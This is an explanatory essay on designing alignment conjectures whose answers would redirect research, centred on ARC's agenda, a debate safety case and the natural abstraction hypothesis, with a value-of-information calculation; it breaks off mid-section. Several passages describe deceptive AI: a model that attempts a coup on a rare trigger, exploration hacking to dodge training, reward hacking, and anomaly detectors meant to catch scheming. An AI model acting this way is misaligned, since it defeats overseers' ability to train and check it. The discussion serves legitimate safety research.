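# Designing alignment conjectures whose proof or refutation would each change research strategy

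## What a conjecture can decide for a research agenda

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone proposes as true without a proof. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A proof would derive it from accepted axioms in steps that anyone can check. A refutation would prove it false, and a single even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes would be enough. Mathematicians have found neither, and little work outside number theory depends on the answer.

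Other conjectures matter more because people have built plans on them. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, some theoretical research programmes rest on claims general enough to write as mathematical conjectures. In principle, researchers could then use a proof or refutation to decide whether to carry on. Whether they could do so in practice depends a good deal on which conjecture they chose and how they worded it.

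### Agendas, load-bearing claims and cruxes

A research agenda has a goal, a planned route to that goal, and load-bearing claims, which must be true for the route to work. Suppose a group plans to analyse the arithmetic inside a language model to forecast when the model will fail. One load-bearing claim is that the arithmetic contains structure that an analysis can find. The group may also believe that its software will run on cheap hardware, but it could be wrong about that without much harm to the plan.

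A claim is a crux if changing your mind about it would change what you do. An entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, gives the example of someone who works on AI safety because they expect transformative AI within the next few decades. If they stopped expecting it, they would work on something else.

Load-bearing claims are often cruxes, but a claim can be one without the other. A group may learn that its route is blocked and stay on it anyway, because the work has useful by-products or because nobody has a better idea. In that case the claim was load-bearing but not a crux. Or a group may believe that a rival approach is hopeless. Its own route does not depend on that claim, but the claim is still a crux if members would switch on learning that the rival approach was promising.

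The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, built a technique called double crux around the idea. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for another statement B that meets three conditions: they also disagree about B, the person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false, and the person who disbelieves A would accept it on learning that B is true. In CFAR's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms. B might be that uniforms soften class distinctions, since rich and poor students can no longer judge one another by their clothes. B is closer to something a person could check.

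When two people who disagree about A find a crux B, CFAR counts that as progress even before anyone has checked B, because both now accept that A is true if B is true and false if B is false. Sabien's *Double Crux*, the chapter on the technique in CFAR's handbook, makes agreement on such if-then statements the condition for success. Sabien also concedes that the method hasn't been formally studied, so it is better to treat it as a vocabulary than as a proven procedure.

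The vocabulary also works quite well in mathematics. Let A be the statement that an agenda is worth pursuing, and let B be a conjecture whose refutation would change the mind of an optimist working on the agenda and whose proof would change the mind of a sceptic who thinks it hopeless. Searching for B should prevent a waste of time that CFAR also describes, in which someone spends ten minutes conclusively proving a side point that could never have changed the listener's mind, and a mathematician can spend ten years on such a proof.

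CFAR mentions in passing that a person sometimes has no single crux but something like eight supporting beliefs, any five of which would suffice. Refuting one of the eight then doesn't change the person's conclusion. Research agendas can have this structure too, and a group that describes one belief as its foundation may find, when that belief is refuted, that the other seven are still enough to justify the agenda.

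A double crux needs two people, but the same test works for a single group and its own plans. Call a conjecture two-sided if its proof and its refutation would each change the present course of work, and one-sided if only one of the answers would. "Change" here means a change in what people do. A refutation might lead a group to drop a project. A proof might lead it to stop hedging, for instance by moving the people who were testing the foundations onto the search for an algorithm. If the group would have moved them in any case, the proof is welcome news and the conjecture is one-sided. (How much each change is worth is a separate calculation.)

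### Tests whose results exclude something

The practice of choosing a question by what its answers would rule out is much older than alignment research. In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing much faster than other sciences mainly because of their researchers' method. These researchers devise several rival hypotheses, find an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it carefully enough to get a clean result, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt compared this to climbing a tree, where the result at each fork decides which branch to take.

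*Strong Inference* describes how chemists tested whether the bonds in a benzene ring alternate or are all equivalent. There should be five disubstituted derivatives (compounds in which other groups replace two of the ring's hydrogen atoms) if the bonds alternate, and three if they are equivalent. They found three, but finding five would have been just as informative.

Platt recommended a private test, which he called "The Question", for any theory or experiment a scientist hears about. The scientist asks what experiment could disprove the theory, or what hypothesis the experiment disproves. Someone who hears a new alignment conjecture can similarly ask its author whose research plan would end if the conjecture were refuted, and whose would end if it were proved.

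The analogy between experiments and conjectures is imperfect, partly because mathematics can give more conclusive answers. Platt followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that science has disproofs but no proofs, because a better explanation may always turn up later. Mathematics has both proofs and disproofs. A conjecture and its negation leave no room for a third hypothesis, so an answer in either direction closes a branch permanently.

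The mathematician, however, has to argue that a theorem about an idealised object applies to a neural network, whereas the count of benzene's derivatives is already a fact about benzene. Platt was wary of mathematics without such an argument. He wrote that scientists can catch phenomena in a logical box or a mathematical box, and that the mathematical one is "fine-grained but flimsy" and holds only what the coarser logical box has already caught. For an agenda, the logical box is the plain argument that the plan fails if the claim fails, which a formal statement can sharpen but not replace.

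O'Donohue and Buchanan criticized Platt's essay in 2001 in *The weaknesses of strong inference*, and Platt's explanation of why some sciences move fast does rest on examples he picked himself. The rule about tests needs much less support than this historical explanation, because a test isn't needed to choose the next step if every possible result leads to the same one.

### What the Alignment Research Center said

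The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit organisation that aims to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021 after four years leading alignment research at OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. A guest who spent two weeks there reported in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it had a reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online survey of safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on this kind of agenda.

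ARC's researchers want formal explanations of why a trained network behaves as it does, deduced from the network's internal workings. Humans need not be able to understand these explanations. ARC hopes to use them in formally specified tasks, such as detecting when a network produces an output through an abnormal internal process, or estimating the chance of very rare and very bad behaviour. These uses depend on the explanations existing. A network such as GPT-4 predicts its training data far better than a random network would, and ARC needs all of that performance to have structural reasons, not just the parts researchers have interpreted so far.

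In February 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to turn this presupposition into mathematics in a post titled *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The post started from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC had found that some researchers shared this intuition and others did not, and that such an informal statement was hard to argue about. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture is, roughly, that for every circuit with a certain extremely improbable property, there is a short text that lets an efficient checker accept the property as plausible.

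ARC then said it would like to know if the conjecture is false, because it "may" then lose faith that neural networks are explainable, in ARC's sense of the word, and pivot to a new research direction. This statement is useful to have in writing, but it commits ARC to less than a quick reading suggests.

ARC said only that it may pivot if the conjecture is refuted. It did not specify what kind of refutation would be enough or what direction it would take instead. A footnote gives ARC another reason not to pivot, since the conjecture might be false only because of a wording error unrelated to explanations. That reservation is fair, but it leaves ARC to judge whether a refutation matters after seeing it.

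The statement also covers only refutation. ARC does say that if the conjecture were true, a checker of the required kind would be a step towards formalising the non-rigorous arguments that mathematicians use all the time. But this would be progress along the route ARC is already taking, so going by ARC's own words, the conjecture is one-sided. A proof might still redirect the work of ARC or others, but ARC doesn't say so in the post.

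The copy that ARC cross-posted to a discussion forum opens with a note that further weakens the link between the conjecture and the agenda. ARC writes there that it formulated the conjecture in 2023 and that its belief in the conjecture is "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief in the overall agenda. "Partly" suggests that the conjecture is one support among several, as in the case of the eight supporting beliefs. ARC adds that it had not worked directly on the conjecture for a while. Perhaps it thought an answer was out of reach, was confident enough to proceed without one, or saw quicker ways to test the agenda. Each of these reasons would make the conjecture less useful as a guide to what ARC should do next, however interesting it is as mathematics.

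### Circuits, verifiers and complexity classes

ARC stated its conjecture using terms from computational complexity, the study of how much work a computation needs. A few of these terms will recur.

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that takes in bits (0s and 1s) and puts out bits. The circuit for "x and not y" has two inputs and two gates, and it outputs 1 only when x is 1 and y is 0. Circuits look humble, but they can express a great deal of mathematics, as Alignment Research Center shows with Goldbach's conjecture. Take a circuit that reads five numbers k, p, q, a and b, and outputs 1 when p + q = 2k and the product ab equals neither p nor q. Goldbach's conjecture then becomes the claim that for every k above 1 there are numbers p and q above 1 for which the circuit outputs 1, whatever a and b above 1 one feeds in. (A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so each size of k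 needs its own.)

A circuit is reversible if every gate in it sends different inputs to different outputs, so the input can always be recovered from the output. A NOT gate is reversible, but an AND gate is not, because three different pairs of inputs produce an output of 0. The Toffoli gate computes AND reversibly by taking three bits, leaving the first two unchanged, and flipping the third when the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original bits.

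An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length n, such as n². Theorists use this as their rough standard of efficiency. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while an algorithm that tried every possible input to a circuit with 100 input bits would need 2¹⁰⁰ trials, which is more than 10³⁰.

The class P consists of the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer. The question "Does this circuit output 1 on this input?" is in P because running the circuit answers it.

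Deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on any input at all looks much harder. But if the answer is yes, an input that works is a short proof. An efficient checking algorithm, called a verifier, can check the answer with the help of this extra text, called an advice string. NP is the class of questions that have a verifier that accepts some short advice string whenever the answer is yes and rejects every string when the answer is no.

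Questions in coNP have short evidence for "no" answers. "Does this circuit output 0 on every input?" is in coNP because a single input that yields a 1 proves the answer is no. *Quantum Uncomputation of Clean and Dirty Ancilla Qubits* (2026) contains an example about reversible circuits. The question is whether the circuit's function is still reversible when some input bits are fixed at 0 and the output bits in the same positions are ignored. If the circuit swaps two bits, fixing the second input bit and ignoring the second output bit leaves a function that always outputs 0. The answer is therefore no, and two inputs with the same output are enough to prove it. In general, this question is coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and as hard as any other question there.

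Nobody knows whether NP and coNP are the same class. If they were, every circuit that always outputs 0 would have a short, checkable certificate showing that it does, and most complexity theorists expect that some do not. ARC describes its conjecture as a much weaker version of NP = coNP. It concerns an improbable property of circuits that a single input can disprove. Under the conjecture, every circuit with the property has an advice string that makes a verifier accept it. The verifier may also accept some circuits that lack the property, provided that for 99% of random circuits no advice string makes it accept. If the verifier had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP.

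This more forgiving kind of advice string resembles a heuristic argument, which makes a mathematical claim plausible without proving it. For example, mathematicians believe that each digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. They believe it because they see no reason for one digit to be favoured, and they would revise the belief if someone pointed out such a reason.

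A proof of ARC's conjecture would establish that a suitable verifier exists, and a refutation that none does. Either result would be a fact about algorithms, and a small research group would still have to decide what it means for its own work. What must be true of a conjecture for both a proof and a refutation to change what the group does?

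## Finding the claims an agenda depends on

The conjecture has to express a claim that the group's plan depends on. Finding such a claim can be hard even for insiders. David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, noticed that nobody had written down many of the key questions the team was working on. He volunteered to write them down, but he could never describe the plan to the satisfaction of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, the two colleagues who understood it best. He published his account, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), only after leaving.

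A group can avoid some of this trouble by working backwards from its goal. It writes each step of the plan as a claim that could be false, then supposes each one false in turn to see which ones the plan depends on. The group should settle the goal first, because a more modest goal usually depends on fewer claims.

### ARC's plan, step by step

Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, described ARC's plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), though he stresses that he doesn't speak for the whole organisation. While a company trains a model, ARC's tools would detect structure as it forms in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The tools would turn this structure into advice for an estimator of quantities such as the probability that the model causes a catastrophe. The company would then train the model to make the estimate small. Ordinary testing is a poor substitute because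 random sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare, as ARC points out in *Competing with sampling*.

Winer lists five ingredients, beginning with mechanistic estimators, which deduce an answer from how a system works without assuming that unseen cases resemble sampled ones. He admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but he gives an example from number theory. Suppose that 520 of 1,000 numbers sampled from those up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Sampling gives an estimate of 52% for the whole range. A mechanistic estimator could start at 50%, presuming that odd and even are equally common, and treat each number as unrelated to the others. The sample contains 20 more than the 500 expected, so the estimate rises by 20 in a billion, to about 50.000002%.

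This estimator would do badly if the numbers were related after all. ARC's claim is that some heuristic argument would then point out the relation, and that the estimator could use it as advice. (Its matching sampling principle, roughly, is that mechanistic estimators can do at least as well as sampling at equal cost.)

The second ingredient is a set of tools for finding such advice in a trained network. Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Another worry is that a network's weights could be scrambled. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the finished code beyond its input-output behaviour, and analysing weights scrambled like this after training would be hopeless. ARC hopes to avoid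 this problem by watching the weights form during training.

The plan therefore also depends on a non-mathematical condition, access to training from the start. A company might only be adjusting a base model it built years earlier. Matolcsi thinks ARC accepts that this could be fatal to the plan unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch.

Winer's third ingredient is a way to handle real data, such as what people type into a chatbot, which no known formula describes. In the simplest case, ARC knows that the inputs follow a bell curve and knows its width but not its centre. It can use samples to locate the centre and deduce the rest. Winer thinks sampling real data is safe because nothing has optimised the data to fool people, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so.

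The fourth ingredient is a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad. Winer calls it the most neglected part of the agenda. The last ingredient, which he marks as optional, is mechanistic anomaly detection, a tool for noticing when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons.

Here is what happens when each of these becomes a claim and the claim turns out to be false:

| Claim | Consequence if it is false |
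|---|---|
| Surprising behaviour in a network always has a structural reason | Some estimates are badly wrong and no advice can correct them, so the plan fails |
| Software can find the reason at an affordable cost | Explanations exist, but developers can't use them on large models, so the plan fails |
| ARC's tools can watch training from the start | The tools may miss hidden structure, and the company may have to train a new model |
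| The method works for real-world inputs | ARC can explain networks only on formally defined inputs, such as random bits |
| Someone can define a score for outcomes | ARC can predict behaviour but has no target for training |
| A tool can detect good results reached for the wrong reasons | The plan continues without the tool |

Only the last verdict is Winer's. The others follow from how the steps connect, and someone who sees an easy repair might dispute them.

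### Two bets and a 10% chance

Christiano, ARC's executive director, wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC's plan rests mainly on two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he believes is "very likely to be true". He argues that when results in mathematics and physics have contradicted a first analysis, people have in essentially every case eventually understood enough for their analysis to agree approximately with the result. For example, a simulation of billiard balls may show them favouring one side of the table when the first analysis predicted an even spread, or a search algorithm may succeed 99% of the time when the analysis predicted 1%. Nobody can yet analyse the weights of GPT-5.6 to predict how often it will solve randomly generated maths problems, but Christiano thinks this is only because neural networks are so much more complex than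 anything mathematicians have tried to explain.

The other bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon should not be much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, finds the behaviours of a network, so Christiano hopes it can find their explanations too. He puts this at "less than 50-50". The historical evidence may be weaker than it looks, since mathematicians choose what to study and may prefer phenomena they have some hope of explaining.

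ARC had singled out this weakness in an earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* It listed three challenges: formalising heuristic arguments, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation. Finding explanations seemed the most likely main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to expect it to be tractable. But a group can be right about its riskiest claim and still be far too confident about the others. ARC predicted significant progress on the other two challenges within six months. By 2025, according to Matolcsi, it had deprioritised the formal language for heuristic arguments, and in 2026 Winer couldn't say how the checking would work.

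Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. These goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently, extend the methods to real-world data, and answer questions that sampling can't. If "very likely" means 90% and the bet on tractability has a 50% chance, both bets succeed 45% of the time, and the 10% figure implies that everything else works out in about 22% of those cases. If the bet on tractability has a 15% chance instead, that share rises to about 74%. Christiano's numbers fit either case, so they don't show how much of the risk lies outside the two bets.

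ARC's best-known conjecture, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, addresses the bet Christiano is more confident about. It concerns only whether suitable advice strings exist, not how hard they are to find.

### Objections from former insiders

Matolcsi gives the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of success, while he says ARC researchers usually gave it 10–20%. He chose this number partly because of its consequences for his own career, explaining that if he gave a higher one merely out of fear of overconfidence, the stakes would oblige him to work at ARC. His reasons are more useful than his number, and ARC has presented them to readers of its blog.

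One of them concerns the claim that explanations always exist. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

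Matolcsi worried most about what he calls empirical regularities. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data does, and there is nothing further to explain inside the network. But if ARC also accepted "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact about the data, it would miss a deceptive model. Matolcsi saw no principled place to draw the line. Trying to explain everything would be no better, because a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects them. ARC's software could then use up its computing budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity.

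Mark Xu replied that training already solves a problem of this kind. Gradient descent produces a model that memorises some facts and derives others, without anyone specifying which, and a well-designed search for explanations should make the same trade-offs. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because training only has to find a model that performs well, while the search for explanations also has to uncover scheming, even when that does nothing to explain the model's performance.

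Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, defended the smaller goal of developing a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers can convincingly apply to neural networks. Under that goal, anomaly detection is a test case that the agenda can do without. But Hilton later agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic alignment application can avoid empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about learns from empirical data. The agenda therefore still depends on the claim about real-world inputs, even with the smaller goal.

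Christiano replied in 2026 by changing the claim. ARC was once willing to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about data from an unknown source. It also hopes that a single explanation, about as large as the network itself, will help answer typical questions about that network, so that ARC no longer has to decide which facts deserve an explanation. Christiano grants that the new claim is more ambitious. It is also easier to refute, because ARC can't excuse a failure to explain a chess-playing network by calling its behaviour an empirical regularity. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with the new version.

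In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi points to an easily missed claim in Winer's list, that training against the estimate would remove the dangerous behaviour. In an example he borrows from Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised, and then attempts a coup. The correct factors have an astronomically small probability of appearing in any set of test inputs that people can describe today. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be so small that training against it would probably leave the model's plan intact. ARC acknowledged the problem, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

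People can also object to an agenda because they have overlooked a claim it depends on. A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial left thinking it was hopeless to combine statistics and logic in a single language of heuristic arguments. After talking with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, the mathematician realised how much depended on the no-coincidence principle and publicly withdrew the objection.

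Suppose the last output bit of a circuit is always 0. If this bit depends on only three input bits, a random circuit would give 0 in all eight cases with a probability of 1 in 256, which is unlikely but could plausibly happen by chance. Or the circuit might test cases of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and output 1 only if it finds a failure. The bit is then always 0 because the hypothesis holds for those cases, and showing this may take a proof. If every surprising property has a reason, a language for reasons needs both statistics and proofs. The mathematician still expects very ambitious versions of the principle to fail because of cryptography or unprovable truths.

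### The claims behind a safety case for debate

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have done the same exercise more systematically for another agenda. In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It rests on four claims:

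1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game, in which neither can gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a fixed limit.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The argument as written depends on all four claims. Buhl and colleagues break each claim down until they reach evidence, and they leave the box blank where they have none. One blank box is for the claim that training would most likely miss the equilibrium because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They call this claim "mostly a hunch". They also don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking, which they describe as a major gap.

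Another blank box is the one for stability, the assumption that small changes in the probabilities fed into the computation don't change its outcome. The agenda needs stability for the agent to be useful, but not for it to be safe, because if stability fails for a question, the debate protocol they have in mind returns no answer.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", but the sketch gives researchers a list of gaps to fill. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau says the team hopes to turn such assumptions into "crisp theoretical statements or clean evaluations" that many people can work on in parallel.

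### When nobody can state the decisive claim

Some claims are hard to state as conjectures, and mechanistic anomaly detection is the clearest case in ARC's agenda. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. ARC wants to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. It hopes to explain why the cameras normally show a diamond, then raise an alarm when they show one for a different reason. According to Winer, success would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (gaming the measure that training rewards), but nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and he can't even begin to say how the method would work.

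The phrase "a different reason" is hard to define. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond and an honest AI that shoots them down with its own nanobots. The diamond is safe, but through a mechanism that never appeared in training, so a detector using a strict definition would raise a false alarm. A detector using a loose definition might miss a scheming model's betrayal, because the model is still doing whatever helps it gain power, as it did when it behaved well in training.

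The score for outcomes has a similar problem. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that even a complete account of a model's computation wouldn't show which features matter for alignment, since that depends on what people meant and the context in which they asked.

A group in this position can keep trying to clarify the decisive claim, or it can formalise the next most decisive one. ARC has mostly done the second, with some success. Winer reports that technical work on estimators has made the big picture clearer, and that within a few months ARC went from not knowing how to approach real data to having a series of bounded questions about it. ARC can also give work on estimators to academics who know particular kinds of system well, which it can't do with a problem that nobody can state.

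A group that puts off a claim may never return to it. While at ARC, Matolcsi noticed that colleagues often postponed the hardest questions until they could solve the problem of empirical regularities, on which they had made no real progress. He compared the team to people building a bridge across the Atlantic by laying bricks in Liverpool and a road in New York.

Probably the best compromise is to formalise something that the undefined claim implies. One candidate is ARC's safe distillation task, in which a company has a slow model it trusts and trains a fast, untrusted model to give the same answers. The task is to detect when the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, without taking the time to run the slow model. An anomaly is then defined as such a difference. Matolcsi understands that ARC considers solving this task necessary for anomaly detection in general.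 If so, a proof that the task is impossible would rule out the general method before anyone had defined it. Matolcsi is pessimistic about the task. If the slow model searches every possible line of play in chess and the fast one is a neural network, he can't imagine finding parts of the network that correspond to parts of the search.

Researchers may also be able to change the plan so that it depends on a claim they can state. Buhl and colleagues find scheming hard to define, so they ask instead for an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. The guarantee is useful only if the reward is mostly trustworthy, which shifts part of the burden onto the human judges, but it gives researchers a reasonably well-defined problem.

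If neither approach is available, the group should still formalise the next claim when refuting it would be enough to end the plan. The group should also keep someone working on the undefined claim, and it shouldn't treat a proof of the formalised claim as evidence for the undefined one.

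## Working out what each answer would change and what it is worth

Once a group has found a claim it can state, it should write down what it would do on learning the answer. It should do this before anyone attempts the mathematics, because afterwards it will be tempted to decide that the answer supports whatever it is already doing. Take the group imagined earlier, which plans to forecast a language model's failures by analysing the arithmetic inside it. Suppose most of its members are looking for an algorithm that finds structure in the arithmetic, some are testing whether the structure exists, and a few are improving ordinary tests as a fallback. Its table of outcomes might look like this:

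| Answer | Work that stops | Work that starts | Work that gets more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the structure exists | Tests of whether it exists, and the fallback | Trials on a large model | The search for an algorithm |
| Refutation | The search for an algorithm | A search for a weaker claim that would support a smaller goal | Ordinary tests |
| No answer after two years | Attempts to settle the conjecture | A review of the plan | None |

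The group should compare what it would do after each answer with its present mix of work, which it will continue until an answer arrives. Reassigning the mathematicians working on the conjecture doesn't count as a change, since they will need something else to do whichever answer they find.

The entries should also be specific enough that a colleague would notice if the group ignored them. "Reconsider our direction" is too vague, and so is ARC's statement that it may pivot.

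### The unique games conjecture

The unique games conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, has well-understood consequences whether it is true or false. It concerns a puzzle about colouring the nodes of a network, where each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. In the simplest version there are two colours, and the ends of every link must differ. This version is easy because the colour of one node determines the colours of its neighbours, and so on through the network until the colouring is complete or two rules conflict. The blog post *unique games a three act play* (2010) describes Khot's puzzle as a clever generalisation of this one. With more colours, one can repeat the same method for each possible colour of the first node, which will find a colouring that satisfies every rule if one exists.

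The method fails when even the best colouring violates a few rules. Khot conjectured that with enough colours it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from networks where no colouring satisfies more than 1%. He conjectured the same for 99.9% and 0.1%, and for thresholds even closer to 100% and 0%.

If Khot's narrow-sounding conjecture is true, many other problems are hard to solve even approximately. The Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* recounts that this surprised computer scientists. In one of these problems, max-cut, the task is to divide a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. A random division gets at least half of the maximum on average, and an algorithm from 1994 gets about 87.8%. If the conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee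 a higher percentage unless P = NP. Scott Aaronson's blog post *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* mentions dozens of important problems with a limit of this kind.

A proof would therefore give algorithm designers a good reason to stop trying to beat 87.8% on all networks and work on special kinds of network instead. A refutation would probably come as an efficient algorithm for the colouring puzzle. That algorithm wouldn't necessarily improve on 87.8%, but it would give researchers a new technique to try on max-cut and remove their main reason for thinking the old algorithm is the best possible. Limits derived from the conjecture would need another basis.

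Researchers have since found partial answers that point in opposite directions. In 2010, researchers published an approximation algorithm for the puzzle that runs in subexponential time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exhaustive search. (For n = 10,000, an algorithm that takes 2 to the power √n steps needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.) According to *Subexponential Algorithms for Unique Games and Related Problems*, the algorithm doesn't refute the conjecture but suggests that the puzzle is significantly easier than NP-hard problems such as Max 3Sat, for which researchers don't expect such an algorithm. In 2018, however, Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of the 2-to-2 games theorem. It implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where about half the rules can hold together from networks where almost none can. Khot's conjecture makes the same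 claim with "almost all" in place of "about half".

Even a partial answer can redirect work. To prove the conjecture, someone would probably translate a known hard problem, such as 3Sat, into colouring puzzles. If 3Sat needs exponential time, the puzzles must be much larger than the 3Sat problems they encode, or the 2010 algorithm would solve 3Sat too quickly. Anyone looking for a proof can skip the translations that keep the puzzles small.

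The conjecture has also been productive while unanswered. Aaronson writes that even if it is false, the effort to prove or disprove it has had a huge impact on theoretical computer science, and Khot's own survey, *Hardness of Approximation* (2014), covers its connections with analysis and geometry. *Unique Games: A Three Act Play* suggests that stating a great conjecture, true or false, may be one of the best ways to advance a field. This is encouraging for a field that can wait decades, but an alignment group should be more careful about counting by-products as a benefit, because a connection with geometry may not help it reach its goal before its deadline.

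### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is an example from alignment research, and it shows why a table may need more than one row for refutation. In 2021 the researcher John Wentworth began a project to test it. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict what the rest of a gearbox will do, one needs to know only the angle to which the gear has turned. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most of the physical world is like this, and that people and a wide variety of AI systems will arrive at approximately the same summaries. He divided it into three claims:

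- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth thought that the hypothesis, if true, would dramatically simplify alignment. People care about things like trees and other people, not the positions of atoms, so getting an AI system to respect human values first requires connecting those values to the system's concepts. Under the hypothesis, researchers could define the human concepts precisely and expect to find them inside many different systems. They could then concentrate on building a tool to locate them, which Wentworth compared to a thermometer.

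The consequences of a refutation would depend on which claim failed. If abstractability failed, the tool would have no short summaries to find. If only human-compatibility failed, the tool might work perfectly but return concepts that nobody cares about. If only convergence failed, researchers would have to match concepts separately for each type of AI system. Some readers of Wentworth's proposal already doubted convergence, since people in different cultures and academic fields arrive at different concepts despite having nearly identical brains. Those readers could still hope that a system's many useful concepts include the human ones. The most important job would then be to check which ones match.

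Wentworth thought only convergence was mainly a mathematical question, and he expected to need experiments even for that. A theorem about which systems learn which summaries could settle part of the hypothesis without showing that the summaries are human concepts. A group that wrote "proof" in its table would have to specify which claim the proof would establish.

Wentworth planned for the possibility of no answer. Writing as johnswentworth in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he recalled giving himself six months to focus on the project before re-evaluating. With a deadline like this, even having no answer leads to a decision, though not necessarily to a change. A later critique, *Natural Abstractions*, questioned the agenda's progress, research methods and relevance to alignment. The work continued, and an online survey, Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, estimates that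 it involves the equivalent of one to ten full-time people. The objection about relevance matters most for the table. If knowing the concepts wouldn't help anyone align a system, even a proof of all three claims would start much less work than Wentworth hoped.

### Calculating the value of information

A table of outcomes shows whether an answer would change the work, but not whether the change would be worth much. For that, a group needs a rough payoff for each of its options. Let p be its credence in the claim, meaning the probability it gives to the claim being true. Write u(a, true) for the payoff of option a if the claim is true and u(a, false) for the payoff if it is false. If the group has to choose now, the best it can expect is

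V(now) = the largest value, over all options a, of p · u(a, true) + (1 − p) · u(a, false).

If it can learn the answer first, it can choose a different option in each case, and it expects

V(answer) = p · (the largest u(a, true)) + (1 − p) · (the largest u(a, false)).

The value of information is V(answer) − V(now). It is never negative, because the group can always ignore the answer. It is zero if the same option is best whether the conjecture is proved or refuted.

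Suppose a group can commit fully to its agenda, hedge by keeping a serious fallback, or leave for other work. The payoffs below are invented, and their units could be anything the group cares about.

| Option | Payoff if the claim is true | Payoff if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 10 | 0 |
| Hedge | 7 | 4 |
| Leave | 3 | 6 |

The expected payoffs are 10p for committing, 4 + 3p for hedging and 6 − 3p for leaving. Hedging beats leaving when p is above 1/3, and it beats committing when p is below 4/7. At a credence of 0.5, hedging is therefore best, with an expected payoff of 5.5. If the group knew the answer for certain, it would commit after a proof and leave after a refutation. That gives it an even chance of 10 or 6, for an expected payoff of 8, so the answer is worth 8 − 5.5 = 2.5.

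At other credences the same payoffs give quite different results:

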